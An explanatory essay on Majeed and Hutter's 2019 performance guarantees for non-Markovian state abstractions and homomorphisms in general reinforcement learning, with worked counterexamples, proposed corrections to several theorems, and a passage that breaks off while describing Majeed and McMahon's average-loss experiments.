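# Majeed and Hutter's performance guarantees for non-Markovian state abstractions

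## What problem does the paper address, and what had been proved before it?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies agents that learn to act from rewards. Most of its theory assumes that the agent faces a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For a small MDP, standard methods find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, with modest computation. Real problems are usually large and often not Markov. Researchers therefore look for abstractions, maps that merge many situations into a few states, and let the agent plan with those states. In *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, Majeed and Hutter (2018) ask when such planning gives nearly optimal behaviour even though the merged process is not Markov. A shorter version appeared at the AAAI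 conference in 2019, and later work cites it by that year.

### The setting

General reinforcement learning drops the Markov assumption. In each cycle the agent picks an action a from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. The history h is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. The environment P assigns to each history and action a probability P(o'r'|ha) for every next observation and reward. P is otherwise unrestricted, so it may be an MDP, a process with hidden states, or one whose rules drift over time. A policy Π assigns to each history a distribution over actions.

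A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each further step. The value V^Π(h) is the expected discounted reward when the agent follows Π from history h onwards, and the action value Q^Π(h,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. The two satisfy

Q^Π(h,a) = Σ P(o'r'|ha) [ r' + γ V^Π(h') ], where h' = hao'r'.

The sum runs over all next observations and rewards, and V^Π(h) is the average of Q^Π(h,a) over the actions that Π picks at h. A star marks the best achievable value, so V*(h) is the largest Q*(h,a) over all actions, and an optimal policy takes an action that attains it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the maximum is 10, which gives a scale for the error bounds below.

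These equations look like those for MDPs, but an agent cannot learn from them in the same way. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left, and that no history ever repeats. An agent in a small MDP improves its estimates by returning to each state many times and counting what followed, but in a table over histories it visits each row at most once. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, the table would also need 8²⁰ rows, about 10¹⁸, for the histories of twenty steps alone.

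Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in this setting. AIXI is an idealised, incomputable agent that weights all computable environments by their simplicity and maximises expected reward. It plans over whole histories, so the question of when a small model can replace them also applies to AIXI.

### State abstraction and the Markov requirement

A state abstraction maps each history h to a state s = ψ(h) in a small finite set and leaves the actions unchanged. The map turns P into a merged process P_ψ, in which the probability of state s' and reward r' after history h and action a is the sum of P(o'r'|ha) over all observations o' that lead to a history in s'. The traditional requirement is that P_ψ be Markov, meaning that any two histories in the same state must give the same probabilities for the next state and reward under every action. Hutter describes this as essentially bisimulation, the standard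 notion of equivalence between MDP states, applied to histories. The requirement is slightly stricter than bisimulation because the whole reward distribution must match, not only its mean.

When the requirement holds, the small MDP has the same optimal values, action values and policy as the original environment, so the agent can solve the small MDP and act on the solution without any loss. (Lower-case p, q, v and π refer to the small MDP.) Chess against an unchanging opponent meets the requirement because it is already Markov. A problem with hidden states becomes Markov if the state records the agent's probabilities over them, though the set of such states may not be small.

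Still, the requirement is strict. Two histories with the same expected future reward for every action must be mapped to different states if they lead to that reward through different transitions. This separation seems unnecessary if the agent only needs to act well, and the work below is largely about how far it can be relaxed.

### Merging actions: homomorphisms and options

A second line of work merges actions along with states. Majeed and Hutter trace it to Ward Whitt's 1978 work on approximating dynamic programs. Ravindran and Barto developed the idea from 2002 as MDP homomorphisms, which merge state-action pairs. For instance, in a maze that is symmetric about its diagonal, moving up on one side can count as the same abstract action as moving right on the other. Their 2004 paper allowed approximate symmetry, and in 2008 Taylor, Precup and Panangaden bounded the performance loss that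 approximate homomorphisms cause. In all of this work the abstract model was itself an MDP, so the Markov requirement remained.

Options are the alternative way to abstract actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced them in 1999, defining an option as a policy together with a set of states where it may start and a set where it stops. One abstract choice, such as leaving a room, can last for many steps. Majeed and Hutter set options aside because, to their knowledge, no performance guarantees existed for them. They add that such guarantees most probably could not exist.

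That was too pessimistic. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (2020), Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues cite analyses of planning with options by Mann and co-authors from 2014 and 2015, and they prove bounds of their own. Each of their options is tied to one abstract state, can start anywhere in that state, and runs until the agent leaves it. If every abstract state has at least one option whose action value is within ε of the optimal option's throughout that state, then some policy over the options loses at most ε/(1−γ) in value. They also bound the loss for three other classes of options, one of which encodes approximate MDP homomorphisms. *Learning Abstract World Model for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) contains another value-loss bound of this kind.

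The 2020 bounds do not cover the 2019 paper's problem. They hold only for finite MDPs. They also concern the best policy that the options can express, whereas planning requires a guarantee for the particular policy obtained from the abstract model.

### Extreme state aggregation

Majeed and Hutter build on Hutter's theory of extreme state aggregation, which he published in 2014, with a journal version in 2016. The theory drops the requirement that state abstractions be Markov. The merged process may depend on the history in any way, and the agent still plans in a small MDP that it builds by averaging.

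The construction needs a set of weights. For each state s and action a, choose a probability distribution B(h|sa) over the histories that ψ merges into s. Then define

p(s'r'|sa) = Σ P_ψ(s'r'|ha) B(h|sa), with the sum over histories h.

This is the state-only form of the surrogate MDP. It is Markov because its probabilities depend only on s and a. It is generally a wrong description of the merged process because it replaces many different behaviours with their average. The agent computes the surrogate's optimal policy π* and then follows the uplifted policy, which takes the action π*(ψ(h)) at history h in the real environment.

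Hutter's Theorem 7 says when the procedure is safe. Suppose that merged histories have close optimal action values, so that |Q*(h,a) − Q*(h̃,a)| ≤ ε for every action a whenever ψ(h) = ψ(h̃). Then, for any environment P and any choice of the weights B, the surrogate's q*(s,a) lies within ε/(1−γ) of Q*(h,a), and the uplifted policy Π satisfies

0 ≤ V*(h) − V^Π(h) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)².

If ε = 0, the uplifted policy is optimal.

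The proof bounds δ, the largest gap between q*(s,a) and Q*(h,a) over all histories and actions. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen a gap, so v*(s) and V*(h) also differ by at most δ. The surrogate's p is exactly the average of the true one-step dynamics over the merged histories, weighted by B. The surrogate's q*(s,a) and the B-average of Q* can therefore differ only through the values after that step, and discounting shrinks this difference to at most γδ. The B-average is within ε of each action value it averages, because the action values of merged histories differ by at most ε. Therefore δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1−γ).

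The action that looks best in the surrogate can then be worse than the truly best action by at most twice this gap, 2ε/(1−γ). The agent may make a mistake of that size at every step, and summing the discounted mistakes multiplies the bound by a second factor of 1/(1−γ).

The proof uses the assumption about Q* only once, to replace the individual histories with their average. The weights in that average do not matter because the assumption makes the averaged values nearly equal, so any choice of weights gives nearly the same result.

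The guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 200ε and the largest possible value is 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. At γ = 0.99 ε must be below 0.005, even though the largest possible value rises to 100. These are worst-case figures. Typical losses may be much smaller, but the theorem does not show whether they are.

For ordinary MDPs, parts of this were already known or followed soon after. Li, Walsh and Littman classified the state abstractions of finite MDPs in 2006. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five of their types, including one that preserves the optimal action values. Merging states with exactly equal Q* loses no value. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017, first version 2016), Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman relaxed exact equality to agreement within ε. They proved the same bound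 as Hutter, 2ε/(1−γ)², by a different method, using induction on the number of steps T taken in the abstract model before switching to the original.

Their paper also gives a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which is the approximate form of the Markov requirement. This bound is 2ε(1 + γ(N−1))/(1−γ)³, where N is the number of original states. Because it grows with N, it would give no guarantee in the general setting, where there are infinitely many histories. The bound for similar action values does not depend on N. Closeness in Q* is therefore the more permissive condition and, on these results, also the one that carries over to histories. Hutter's contribution was a result that requires neither a finite original state space nor a Markov original process.

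### A four-state example

Hutter gives a small example of a merged process that violates the Markov requirement while its values fit the abstraction perfectly. The original process has four raw states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Actions have no effect, so the example concerns only values. The map ψ keeps the last digit, merging 00 with 10 into abstract state 0, and 01 with 11 into abstract state 1. The rewards and transitions below follow Majeed's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and the decimals are for γ = 0.9.

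| Raw state | Abstract state | Reward on leaving | Next raw state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | γ/(2(1+γ)) ≈ 0.237 | 01 or 10, each with probability 1/2 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 01 | 4.74 |
| 01 | 1 | (2+γ)/(2(1+γ)) ≈ 0.763 | 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2 | 5.26 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 00 | 5.26 |

The process stays in abstract state 0 half the time from 00 but never from 10, so the merged process is not even approximately Markov. Yet both members of state 0 have the value γ/(1−γ²), and both members of state 1 have the value 1/(1−γ²).

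The rewards offset this difference. Compared with 10, raw state 00 has a one-half chance of moving to the worse abstract state, whose value is 0.526 lower. After discounting, this lowers the value of 00 by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.526 ≈ 0.237, which equals the extra reward that 00 gives.

Now build the surrogate. Let β be the weight that B gives to 00 within abstract state 0, so that 10 gets 1−β. The surrogate's average reward in state 0 is βγ/(2(1+γ)). It stays in state 0 with probability β/2 and moves to state 1 otherwise. Its value must satisfy

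v(0) = βγ/(2(1+γ)) + γ [ (β/2) v(0) + (1 − β/2) v(1) ].

The two true values differ by v(1) − v(0) = 1/(1+γ), so substituting them makes the square bracket equal to v(1) − β/(2(1+γ)). After multiplication by γ, the term with β cancels the reward exactly, leaving v(0) = γ v(1), which the true values satisfy. In state 1, the same cancellation leaves v(1) = 1 + γ v(0), whatever weight 01 receives there. These equations have only one solution, so every surrogate gives the values 4.74 and 5.26.

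The surrogates still behave quite differently. With β = 0 the model never stays in state 0, and with β = 1 it stays there half the time. An agent that used one of them to predict the next state could be badly wrong, even though its estimates of long-run reward would be exact. The example uses rewards chosen to produce this result and involves no real decision. It proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are in practice.

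### Two remaining limits

Extreme state aggregation does not reduce large action sets. Hutter assumes that the set of actions is finite and fairly small, which he acknowledges is restrictive. His condition also compares merged histories on actions with the same name. The two sides of the symmetric maze above could not be merged, because "up" on one side corresponds to "right" on the other, but the condition would compare it with "up". Hutter discusses permuting the actions only briefly.

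The other limit is that some of Hutter's theorems require exact policy-uniformity, meaning that the policy must act the same way at all the histories the map merges. If it acts differently at even one of them, the theorem does not apply. Majeed and Hutter list four such theorems. Theorems 1, 5 and 6 are about the value of a given policy, and Theorem 9 is about maps that merge histories by their optimal value V* alone. The limit does not affect Theorem 7, the main guarantee for optimal planning, because its proof never uses the assumption.

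The 2019 paper set out to remove both limits, by letting ψ merge history-action pairs and by replacing exact policy-uniformity with weaker conditions.

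## How does the paper merge actions as well as histories, and how much value can be lost?

Majeed and Hutter reduce large action sets as well as histories by applying the map to history-action pairs. Their homomorphism ψ sends each history h and action a to an abstract pair, ψ(h,a) = (s,b), where s belongs to a small set of states and b to a small set of abstract actions. In the symmetric maze, "up" on one side of the diagonal and "right" on the other can share one abstract action. In the earlier work on MDPs, a homomorphism must preserve the dynamics, but Majeed and Hutter require only that ψ be surjective, meaning that every abstract pair has at least one original pair mapped to it.

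Majeed and Hutter also assume that the abstract state s depends only on the history h, written ψ(h) = s, while the abstract action b may depend on both h and the action a. Without this assumption, the agent's current state could depend on the action it takes next. The agent would then have to choose an action before it knew its state, so it could not look up the best abstract action for that state. They call the assumption a causality requirement and leave maps without it to future work.

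The map can assign the same original action to different abstract actions after different histories, and it can assign any number of original actions to one abstract action. If the abstract action b always equals the original action a, the map is an ordinary state abstraction, so Hutter's setting is a special case.

The surrogate MDP again comes from averaging, but the weights now range over pairs. For each abstract pair, the stochastic inverse B gives a probability distribution B(ha|sb) over the original pairs that ψ merges into (s,b). As before, P_ψ(s'r'|ha) is the true probability that the next history falls in state s' with reward r'. The surrogate is

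p_B(s'r'|sb) = Σ P_ψ(s'r'|ha) B(ha|sb), with the sum over histories h and actions a.

Ravindran and Barto used the same kind of average for state-action pairs in an MDP in *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004), with weights that could reflect how often the agent meets each pair. The weights in B may depend on the abstract action as well as the state. Abel and colleagues used weights that depend on the state alone, and Majeed and Hutter object that weights built from an agent's real experience would depend on the action too.

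The agent solves the surrogate for its optimal policy π*. At each history h in state s, the uplifted policy then takes any original action a for which ψ(h,a) = (s,π*(s)).

### A grid world with different dynamics and equal action values

Majeed and Hutter illustrate this freedom with a grid world adapted from Ravindran and Barto. The agent moves up, down, left or right towards a target in the top right corner. It receives a large positive reward for entering the target and a small negative reward r_n for every other step. The grid is almost symmetric about the diagonal through the target. Reflection swaps up with right and down with left, so a homomorphism can merge each cell with its mirror image and roughly halve the number of states.

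Majeed and Hutter then change one cell below the diagonal. The cell above it has value 3.74 and the cell beneath it 3.01, a difference of 0.73. They swap the effects of the two vertical actions, so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up, and shift the two rewards by 0.73γ in opposite directions to compensate.

| Action at the cell | Version | Expected reward | Value of next cell | Action value |
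|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | original | r_n | 3.74 | r_n + 3.74γ |
| up | altered | r_n + 0.73γ | 3.01 | r_n + 3.74γ |
| down | original | r_n | 3.01 | r_n + 3.01γ |
| down | altered | r_n − 0.73γ | 3.74 | r_n + 3.01γ |

The altered cell no longer behaves like its mirror image, where "right" still leads to the cell worth 3.74 with a reward of r_n, but the two cells' action values still match. The altered cell's best action value is also unchanged, so the values of all other cells stay the same.

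The swap is one of infinitely many such changes. If "up" succeeds with probability p and otherwise moves the agent down, an expected reward of r_n + 0.73γ(1−p) keeps the action value of "up" at r_n + 3.74γ for any p. If changes like this were made across the whole grid, an abstraction that requires similar one-step dynamics could merge almost nothing, while one based on action values could still merge every cell with its mirror image.

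The surrogate handles the altered cell correctly whatever the weights. Suppose B gives weight β to "up" at the altered cell and 1−β to "right" at the mirror cell. The average reward is r_n + 0.73γβ and the average value of the next cell is 3.74 − 0.73β, so the average reward plus γ times the average next value is r_n + 3.74γ for every β.

A guarantee based on dynamics is useless here. Ravindran and Barto's bound on the value loss grows with the mismatch in rewards and transition probabilities. For equal weights and γ = 0.9, this one altered cell raises the bound above 65, although the highest cell value that Majeed and Hutter show is 5.16.

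Majeed and Hutter chose the rewards to make the example work. They argue that such cases are more likely in general reinforcement learning, where rewards may depend on the whole history, but do not measure how often these cases occur.

### The guarantees for optimal planning

Theorem 6 covers the traditional case, in which all original pairs merged into (s,b) give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. P_ψ is then Markov, and the surrogate is the same for every B. The surrogate's optimal values equal the original ones, so q*(s,b) = Q*(h,a) and v*(s) = V*(h), and the uplifted policy is optimal.

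Theorem 8 replaces the Markov condition with one on action values. Call ψ Q-uniform if it merges only pairs whose optimal action values differ by at most ε:

|Q*(h,a) − Q*(h',a')| ≤ ε whenever ψ(h,a) = ψ(h',a').

Then for any environment P and any choice of B, the errors |Q*(h,a) − q*(s,b)| and |V*(h) − v*(s)| are both at most 2ε/(1−γ). The uplifted policy Π satisfies

0 ≤ V*(h) − V^Π(h) ≤ 4ε/(1−γ)².

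The bound holds at every history and does not depend on the number of original actions. A machine with thousands of control settings therefore has the same guarantee as one with four, provided the action values of the merged settings are close enough.

As with Hutter's bound, ε must be very small for the bound to be useful. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the surrogate's values are within 0.2 of the true ones, but the bound on the value loss is 4, when no value can exceed 10. The bound stops being informative at ε = (1−γ)/4, half the limit for Hutter's Theorem 7. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.025.

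### Why Theorem 8 holds

The proof extends Hutter's argument for Theorem 7 from histories to history-action pairs. Let Δ be the largest gap between V*(h) and v*(s) over all histories, and let δ be the largest gap between Q*(h,a) and q*(s,b) over all pairs.

**Averaging.** Take the B-average of Q* over the pairs merged into (s,b):

Σ B(ha|sb) Q*(h,a) = Σ B(ha|sb) Σ P(o'r'|ha) [ r' + γ V*(h') ].

Replacing V*(h') with v*(s'), where s' = ψ(h'), changes each value by at most Δ and so changes the whole expression by at most γΔ. The bracket now depends on the next history only through its state and reward, so the inner sum becomes an average under P_ψ. Weighting it by B turns P_ψ into p_B and gives Σ p_B(s'r'|sb) [ r' + γ v*(s') ], which is q*(s,b) by definition. The B-average of Q* is therefore within γΔ of q*(s,b).

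By Q-uniformity, all the action values in the average lie within ε of one another, so each lies within ε of the average. Hence δ ≤ γΔ + ε for any choice of B.

The proof still needs a bound on Δ in terms of δ. Majeed and Hutter choose one representative original pair for every abstract pair. Each action value at h is within ε of its representative's value, so V*(h), the largest action value at h, is within ε of the largest representative value. Each representative value is within δ of the surrogate's q*(s,b), so Δ ≤ δ + ε.

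Together the two inequalities give Δ ≤ γΔ + 2ε, so Δ ≤ 2ε/(1−γ). Substituting this into δ ≤ γΔ + ε shows that δ has the same bound.

Let a be the action that the uplifted policy takes at h. Both V*(h) and Q*(h,a) lie within 2ε/(1−γ) of v*(s) = q*(s,π*(s)), so taking a once and then acting optimally loses at most 4ε/(1−γ).

Majeed and Hutter use a lemma from Hutter to bound the loss that accumulates over repeated steps. If L is the uplifted policy's largest value loss at any history, then L ≤ 4ε/(1−γ) + γL. Solving for L gives the second factor of 1/(1−γ). In the numerical example above, a possible loss of 0.4 per step becomes a possible total loss of 4.

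### A tighter constant and a missing condition

For a state abstraction, the bounds in Theorem 8 are twice as large as those in Hutter's Theorem 7, although the two theorems then make the same assumption. The factor of two arises because the representative pairs introduce ε a second time. Comparing V* and v* directly, which the paper does not do, avoids it.

At a history h in state s, the original actions can be grouped by their abstract action b. Every action value in a group lies within δ of q*(s,b), so the largest does too. Taking the maximum over all groups gives V*(h) from the original action values and v*(s) from the surrogate's, so the two differ by at most δ. Therefore Δ ≤ δ, and the rest of the proof gives δ ≤ γδ + ε. The bound on the value error falls to ε/(1−γ) and the bound on the value loss to 2ε/(1−γ)², which are Hutter's constants. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the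 loss is 2 instead of 4.

The direct argument and the published one have the same gap. Both match the best original action at h with the best abstract action in s, which requires every abstract action b to be available at h, meaning that some original action at h maps to b. Surjectivity doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires each abstract state-action pair to have an original history-action pair that maps to it, possibly at a different history.

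A small example shows that the condition matters. An environment offers two actions. On the first step, one action gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, and all later rewards are 0. Let ψ merge all histories into a single state, mapping the first-step action with reward 1 to b₂ and every other history-action pair to b₁. This map is surjective. Every pair mapped to b₁ has optimal action value 0, and the only pair mapped to b₂ has value 1, so the map is Q-uniform with ε = 0. P_ψ is even Markov.

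But in the surrogate, b₂ is always available and gives a reward of 1 every time. At γ = 0.9, the surrogate's value is 10, while the true value is 1 at the start and 0 afterwards. The uplifted policy is undefined after the first step because no original action then maps to b₂. So Theorems 6 and 8 fail as stated.

Both theorems hold if every abstract action of a state is available at every history in that state, and Theorem 8 then holds with the smaller constants. Ravindran and Barto include this condition in their definition of an MDP homomorphism, which requires the action map at each original state to cover all actions of the corresponding abstract state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses the same definition. The mirror-image map of the grid world satisfies the condition. So does any state abstraction with a fixed set of actions,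 which is why the problem doesn't arise in Hutter's theorem.

### Evaluating an arbitrary policy

Theorems 4, 5 and 7 concern how well the surrogate evaluates a given policy Π, which need not be optimal. They address the other limitation of Hutter's theory, its requirement of exact policy-uniformity.

To evaluate Π in the surrogate, one first has to express it in abstract actions. Let Π_ψ(b|h) be the total probability that Π gives at h to the original actions that map to b. These probabilities may vary among the histories in one state, so Majeed and Hutter pick one of those histories and use its distribution for the whole state. The result is the representative policy π_R. The policy error

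ε_Π(s) = sup Σ_b |π_R(b|s) − Π_ψ(b|h)|, with the supremum over histories h in s,

measures how far Π departs from this choice. It runs from 0, when Π chooses abstract actions alike throughout the state, to 2, when its choices at some history have nothing in common with π_R. Since action values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), using the wrong distribution for one step changes the value by at most ε_Π(s)/(1−γ).

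Theorem 4 applies when P_ψ is Markov. Here ε_Q(s) is the largest difference under Π between the action values of a representative pair and any other pair merged with it, and ε_max is the maximum of ε_Q(s) + ε_Π(s)/(1−γ) over all states. Then v^{π_R}(s) lies within ε_max/(1−γ) of V^Π(h), and q^{π_R}(s,b) lies within γε_max/(1−γ) of Q^Π(h,a). So even an exact Markov model can give the wrong value for a policy that acts differently at merged histories. Theorem 8 needs no ε_Π term because it compares maxima over actions, which don't depend on what a given policy does.

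Theorem 5 states that the values are exact if, in addition, Π has the same distribution over original actions at all merged histories. This condition is wrong for a map that renames actions. In a symmetric maze with the goal in the top right corner, a policy that always goes up reaches the goal from the cells directly below it but not from their mirror images in the top row. The policy meets the condition, but its values differ between these merged cells, so no single v(s) can match both. The theorem is correct if Π chooses each abstract action with the same probability at all merged histories, that is, if ε_Π = 0.

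Theorem 7 drops the Markov condition and assumes instead that the action values Q^Π of merged pairs differ by at most ε. It sets ε(s) = 2ε + ε_Π(s)/(1−γ) and gives

|V^Π(h) − v^{π_R}(s)| ≤ ε(s)/(1−γ) and |Q^Π(h,a) − q^{π_R}(s,b)| ≤ ε + γε(s)/(1−γ).

As printed, these bounds include the policy error only at the current state. That can't be right in general, because a state's value also depends on what the policy does in later states. Suppose state s always leads to state t, where b₁ gives reward 1 and b₂ gives reward 0, and all other rewards are 0. Π chooses b₂ at the histories of t that come from s, and b₁ at the others. If the representative policy comes from one of the other histories, the surrogate value is 1 at t and γ at s, but the true value at s is 0. Both ε and ε_Π(s) are 0, so the printed bound at s is 0, but the actual error at γ = 0.9 is 0.9.

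The mistake occurs where the proof moves from values to action values. After one step, the error in V^Π is that of the next state, but the published inequality still uses ε(s), the error for the current state. Replacing ε(s) with its maximum over all states, as Theorem 4 does, corrects both bounds without changing their constants. Neither theorem requires every abstract action to be available at every history. If π_R uses an action that is missing at some history, ε_Π already includes the resulting difference.

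Relaxing policy-uniformity helps only with policies that randomise, and only when their action probabilities nearly agree at merged histories. In the corrected Theorem 7, the policy error enters the value bound as ε_Π/(1−γ)², so at γ = 0.9 a policy error of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, and one of 0.1 makes it uninformative. A deterministic policy that takes different abstract actions at two merged histories has a policy error of 2, which is far too large for the bound to be informative.

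## Why is it not enough that merged histories have equal value?

Theorem 8 lets an agent merge history-action pairs whose optimal action values nearly agree. For a state abstraction with ten actions, two histories must therefore match on ten numbers. A V-uniform map requires a match on only one, the optimal value:

|V*(h) − V*(h')| ≤ ε whenever ψ(h) = ψ(h').

Such a map can merge many more histories, especially when there are many actions. But V*(h) only measures how much reward the agent can expect if it acts well, and does not identify the action that achieves this.

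The simplest counterexample has two histories and two actions, α and β. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At history 1, α gives a reward of 1 and β gives 0. At history 2, the rewards are swapped. Both histories have value 1, so a V-uniform state abstraction can merge them with ε = 0. A policy that always takes the same action in the merged state then loses 1, the largest possible loss, at one of the two histories. Choosing between the actions with equal probability loses 1/2 at each.

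A homomorphism can avoid this by renaming actions. If ψ merges α at history 1 with β at history 2, and also merges the two worthless actions, the merged pairs have equal action values and Theorem 8 applies. A state abstraction can instead merge histories only if they also share a best action. Hutter makes this assumption in his Theorem 9, and Majeed calls such maps VA-uniform. A good abstract policy then exists, because the agent can always take the shared action. This does not settle whether solving the surrogate leads the agent to that policy.

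### A shared best action can still lose

It need not. Keep γ = 0 and take a small ε above 0, with these rewards:

| | α | β | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 1−ε | 0 | 1−ε |
| History 2 | 1 | 1−ε/2 | 1 |
| Surrogate | 1−ε | 1−ε/2 | 1−ε/2 |

Action α is best at both histories, and their values differ by only ε. The weights B may depend on the action, so B can put all its weight on history 1 for α and on history 2 for β. The surrogate then uses α's lower value and β's higher value, so its optimal action is β. At history 1 the uplifted policy loses 1−ε, which is almost all the value, however small ε is.

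The surrogate's value is still accurate, since 1−ε/2 is within ε/2 of both true values. Only its choice of action is bad. Theorem 8, which holds for any B, doesn't cover this map because the two action values of β are far apart.

The failure requires lopsided weights. With the weights for α as above, β's average exceeds α's only if it gives history 1 a weight below ε/(2−ε), or about 0.005 at ε = 0.01.

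In a separate counterexample from Hutter, two raw states, 0 and 1, have the same best action but values that are far apart. Again, γ = 0. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β gives a reward of 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to each state with probability 1/2. So α is better in both states.

The surrogate merges the two states and weights them by how often the agent would visit each if it always took the same action. An agent that always takes α ends up in state 0, so the surrogate gives α a reward of 1/6. An agent that always takes β spends half its time in each state, so β gets 1/4. Action α looks worse because it leads to the state where rewards are low. These weights come from natural behaviour, unlike those in the previous example. The same example works for every γ below 2/5, and Hutter reports that others work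 for every γ below 1. The two states have optimal values of 1/6 and 1, so the map is far from V-uniform, and the example shows only that a shared best action is not enough by itself.

### From Open Problem 10 to a negative theorem

In 2014 Hutter did not know whether the two conditions together were enough. In Open Problem 10, he asked whether the value loss is at most of order ε/(1−γ)^k, for some power k, when merged histories share a best action and have values within ε of each other. He wrote that a proof would have been the main result of his paper.

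Hutter gave three arguments for a positive answer and saw weaknesses in them. One was that his Theorem 9 gives no loss at ε = 0, so by continuity the loss might stay small for small ε. This fails in the table above because α and β tie in the surrogate at ε = 0, and any positive ε breaks the tie in favour of β. Even Theorem 9 needs a qualification, because an agent that broke the tie by choosing β would lose 1 at history 1. The theorem holds if, for each action, B gives some weight to every merged history.

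Hutter also drew an analogy with his Theorem 7, which does bound the loss, but he called this argument weak because the proofs differ. His last argument was that if the surrogate chooses action ã, the B-average of Q*(h,ã) must be close to V*. No single Q*(h,ã) can exceed V*(h), so Q*(h,ã) can be much lower than V*(h) only at histories to which B gives little weight. He warned that such histories might invalidate a proof, and history 1 in the table is one.

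The journal version, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016), settled the question in the negative with Theorem 10. In Majeed's restatement, for any γ and any number C, there are an environment, a map and weights B for which merged histories share an optimal action and have optimal values within ε of each other, but the uplifted policy loses at least C at some history.

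The loss can reach any size C only if rewards can fall outside the usual range from 0 to 1, because rewards within that range limit the loss to at most 1/(1−γ). In the table, changing the reward for β at history 1 from 0 to −C is enough to produce a loss of size C.

Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss can be close to the maximum. In one example, the first history gives the same rewards as history 2, and every later history gives the same rewards as history 1, regardless of the agent's earlier actions. The abstraction merges all histories into one state, and B, chosen as before, puts β's weight on the first history and α's on a later one. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the optimal value is 9.91 at the start and 9.90 afterwards. In the surrogate, β is always optimal and has a value of 9.95. In the real environment, β gives a reward of 0.995 at the first history and 0 at every later one, so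 an agent that always chooses β loses 8.915 in value at the start and 9.90 at every later history.

### What Theorems 9 and 10 of the 2019 paper guarantee

Majeed and Hutter add a condition on B, with its own error term ε_B, instead of assuming that merged histories share a best action. They treat B as a joint distribution over histories, original actions, states and abstract actions. Suppose b is the surrogate's optimal action in state s. At each history h in s, B gives a probability B(ab|h) that original action a occurs together with b. The weight on a is this probability divided by B(b|s), the probability of b in the state as a whole. The condition requires the weighted sum of Q*(h,a) over original actions to be within ε_B of V*(h) at every merged history.

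In words, the original actions that B associates with the surrogate's choice must be nearly optimal, and B must associate that choice about equally with all the merged histories.

For a given policy Π, Theorem 9 assumes that V^Π differs by at most ε between merged histories and that the ε_B condition holds for Π and its representative policy π_R. Then v^{π_R}(s) is within (ε+ε_B)/(1−γ) of V^Π(h). The theorem bounds only the difference between q^{π_R} and the B-average of Q^Π, so the error for an individual history-action pair can be much larger.

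Theorem 10 is the version for optimal values:

|V*(h) − v*(s)| ≤ 3(ε+ε_B)/(1−γ)².

Again, q* is close only to a B-average, within γ times the same bound. There is no bound on the value loss of the uplifted policy.

A shorter proof improves the value bound to (ε+ε_B)/(1−γ). Let Δ be the largest gap between V* and v*. As in the proof of Theorem 8, each q*(s,b) is within γΔ of the B-average of Q*. No action value exceeds the optimal value of its history, so v*(s) is at most V*(h) + ε + γΔ. By the ε_B condition, the B-average for the surrogate's chosen action is at least V*(h) − ε − ε_B, so v*(s) is at least V*(h) − ε − ε_B − γΔ. Hence Δ ≤ γΔ + ε + ε_B.

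If a state abstraction merges only histories that share a best action, applying the lower bound to that action removes ε_B. The bound becomes ε/(1−γ), compared with 3ε/(1−γ)² in Hutter's Theorem 9. At γ = 0.9, that is 10ε instead of 300ε. Hutter had written that he did not know whether his upper bound could be improved.

In the example from the table, suppose B gives the two histories equal weight overall, with α always occurring at history 1 and β always at history 2. Then β has probability 1/2 in the state as a whole, so its weight is 0 at history 1 and 2 at history 2. The weighted sums are 0 and 2−ε, while the optimal values are 1−ε and 1. Both gaps are 1−ε, so ε_B = 1−ε, which is close to 1. Theorem 10 then bounds the value error by 3, although no value exceeds 1.

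Majeed and Hutter say their condition is weaker than policy-uniformity. The example contradicts this, since the optimal policy takes α at both histories but ε_B is still almost 1. Hutter's Theorem 9 gives a useful bound of 3ε for this example.

In the exact case, where ε + ε_B = 0, Theorem 10 also guarantees that the optimal actions at all merged histories map to the surrogate's optimal action. This is enough to make the uplifted policy optimal for a state abstraction, but not for a homomorphism, because worse actions may map to the same abstract action. Suppose α gives reward 1 and β gives reward 0 at every history, ψ maps both to a single abstract action b, and B puts all its weight on α. Then ε and ε_B are both 0 and the guarantee holds, but the uplifted policy may take either action, so it may receive no reward at all.

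### Losses on average

These counterexamples are worst cases, and in some of them low-weight histories cause the loss. A bound might therefore still hold on average. Majeed tests this in chapter 11 of his thesis, which adapts joint work with McMahon from 2019. The maps in question all merge histories that share a best action and have values within ε of each other.

The first conjecture is that the average loss over the histories in a state, weighted by B for the surrogate's chosen action, is of order ε/(1−γ)^k. The second concerns finite MDPs in which every state remains reachable. There, both B and the weights in the average come from the long-run frequencies of states under the uplifted policy.

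A randomly drawn MDP almost never has states that such a map could merge. Majeed and McMahon therefore used a method by Johnston, which draws random action values for the abstract states and then adds values for non-optimal actions to obtain the underlying MDP. They also added a tiny probability to every transition so that every state stayed reachable. For each action, they set B from how often the agent visits each state in the long run if it always takes that action, as in Hutter's two-state example.

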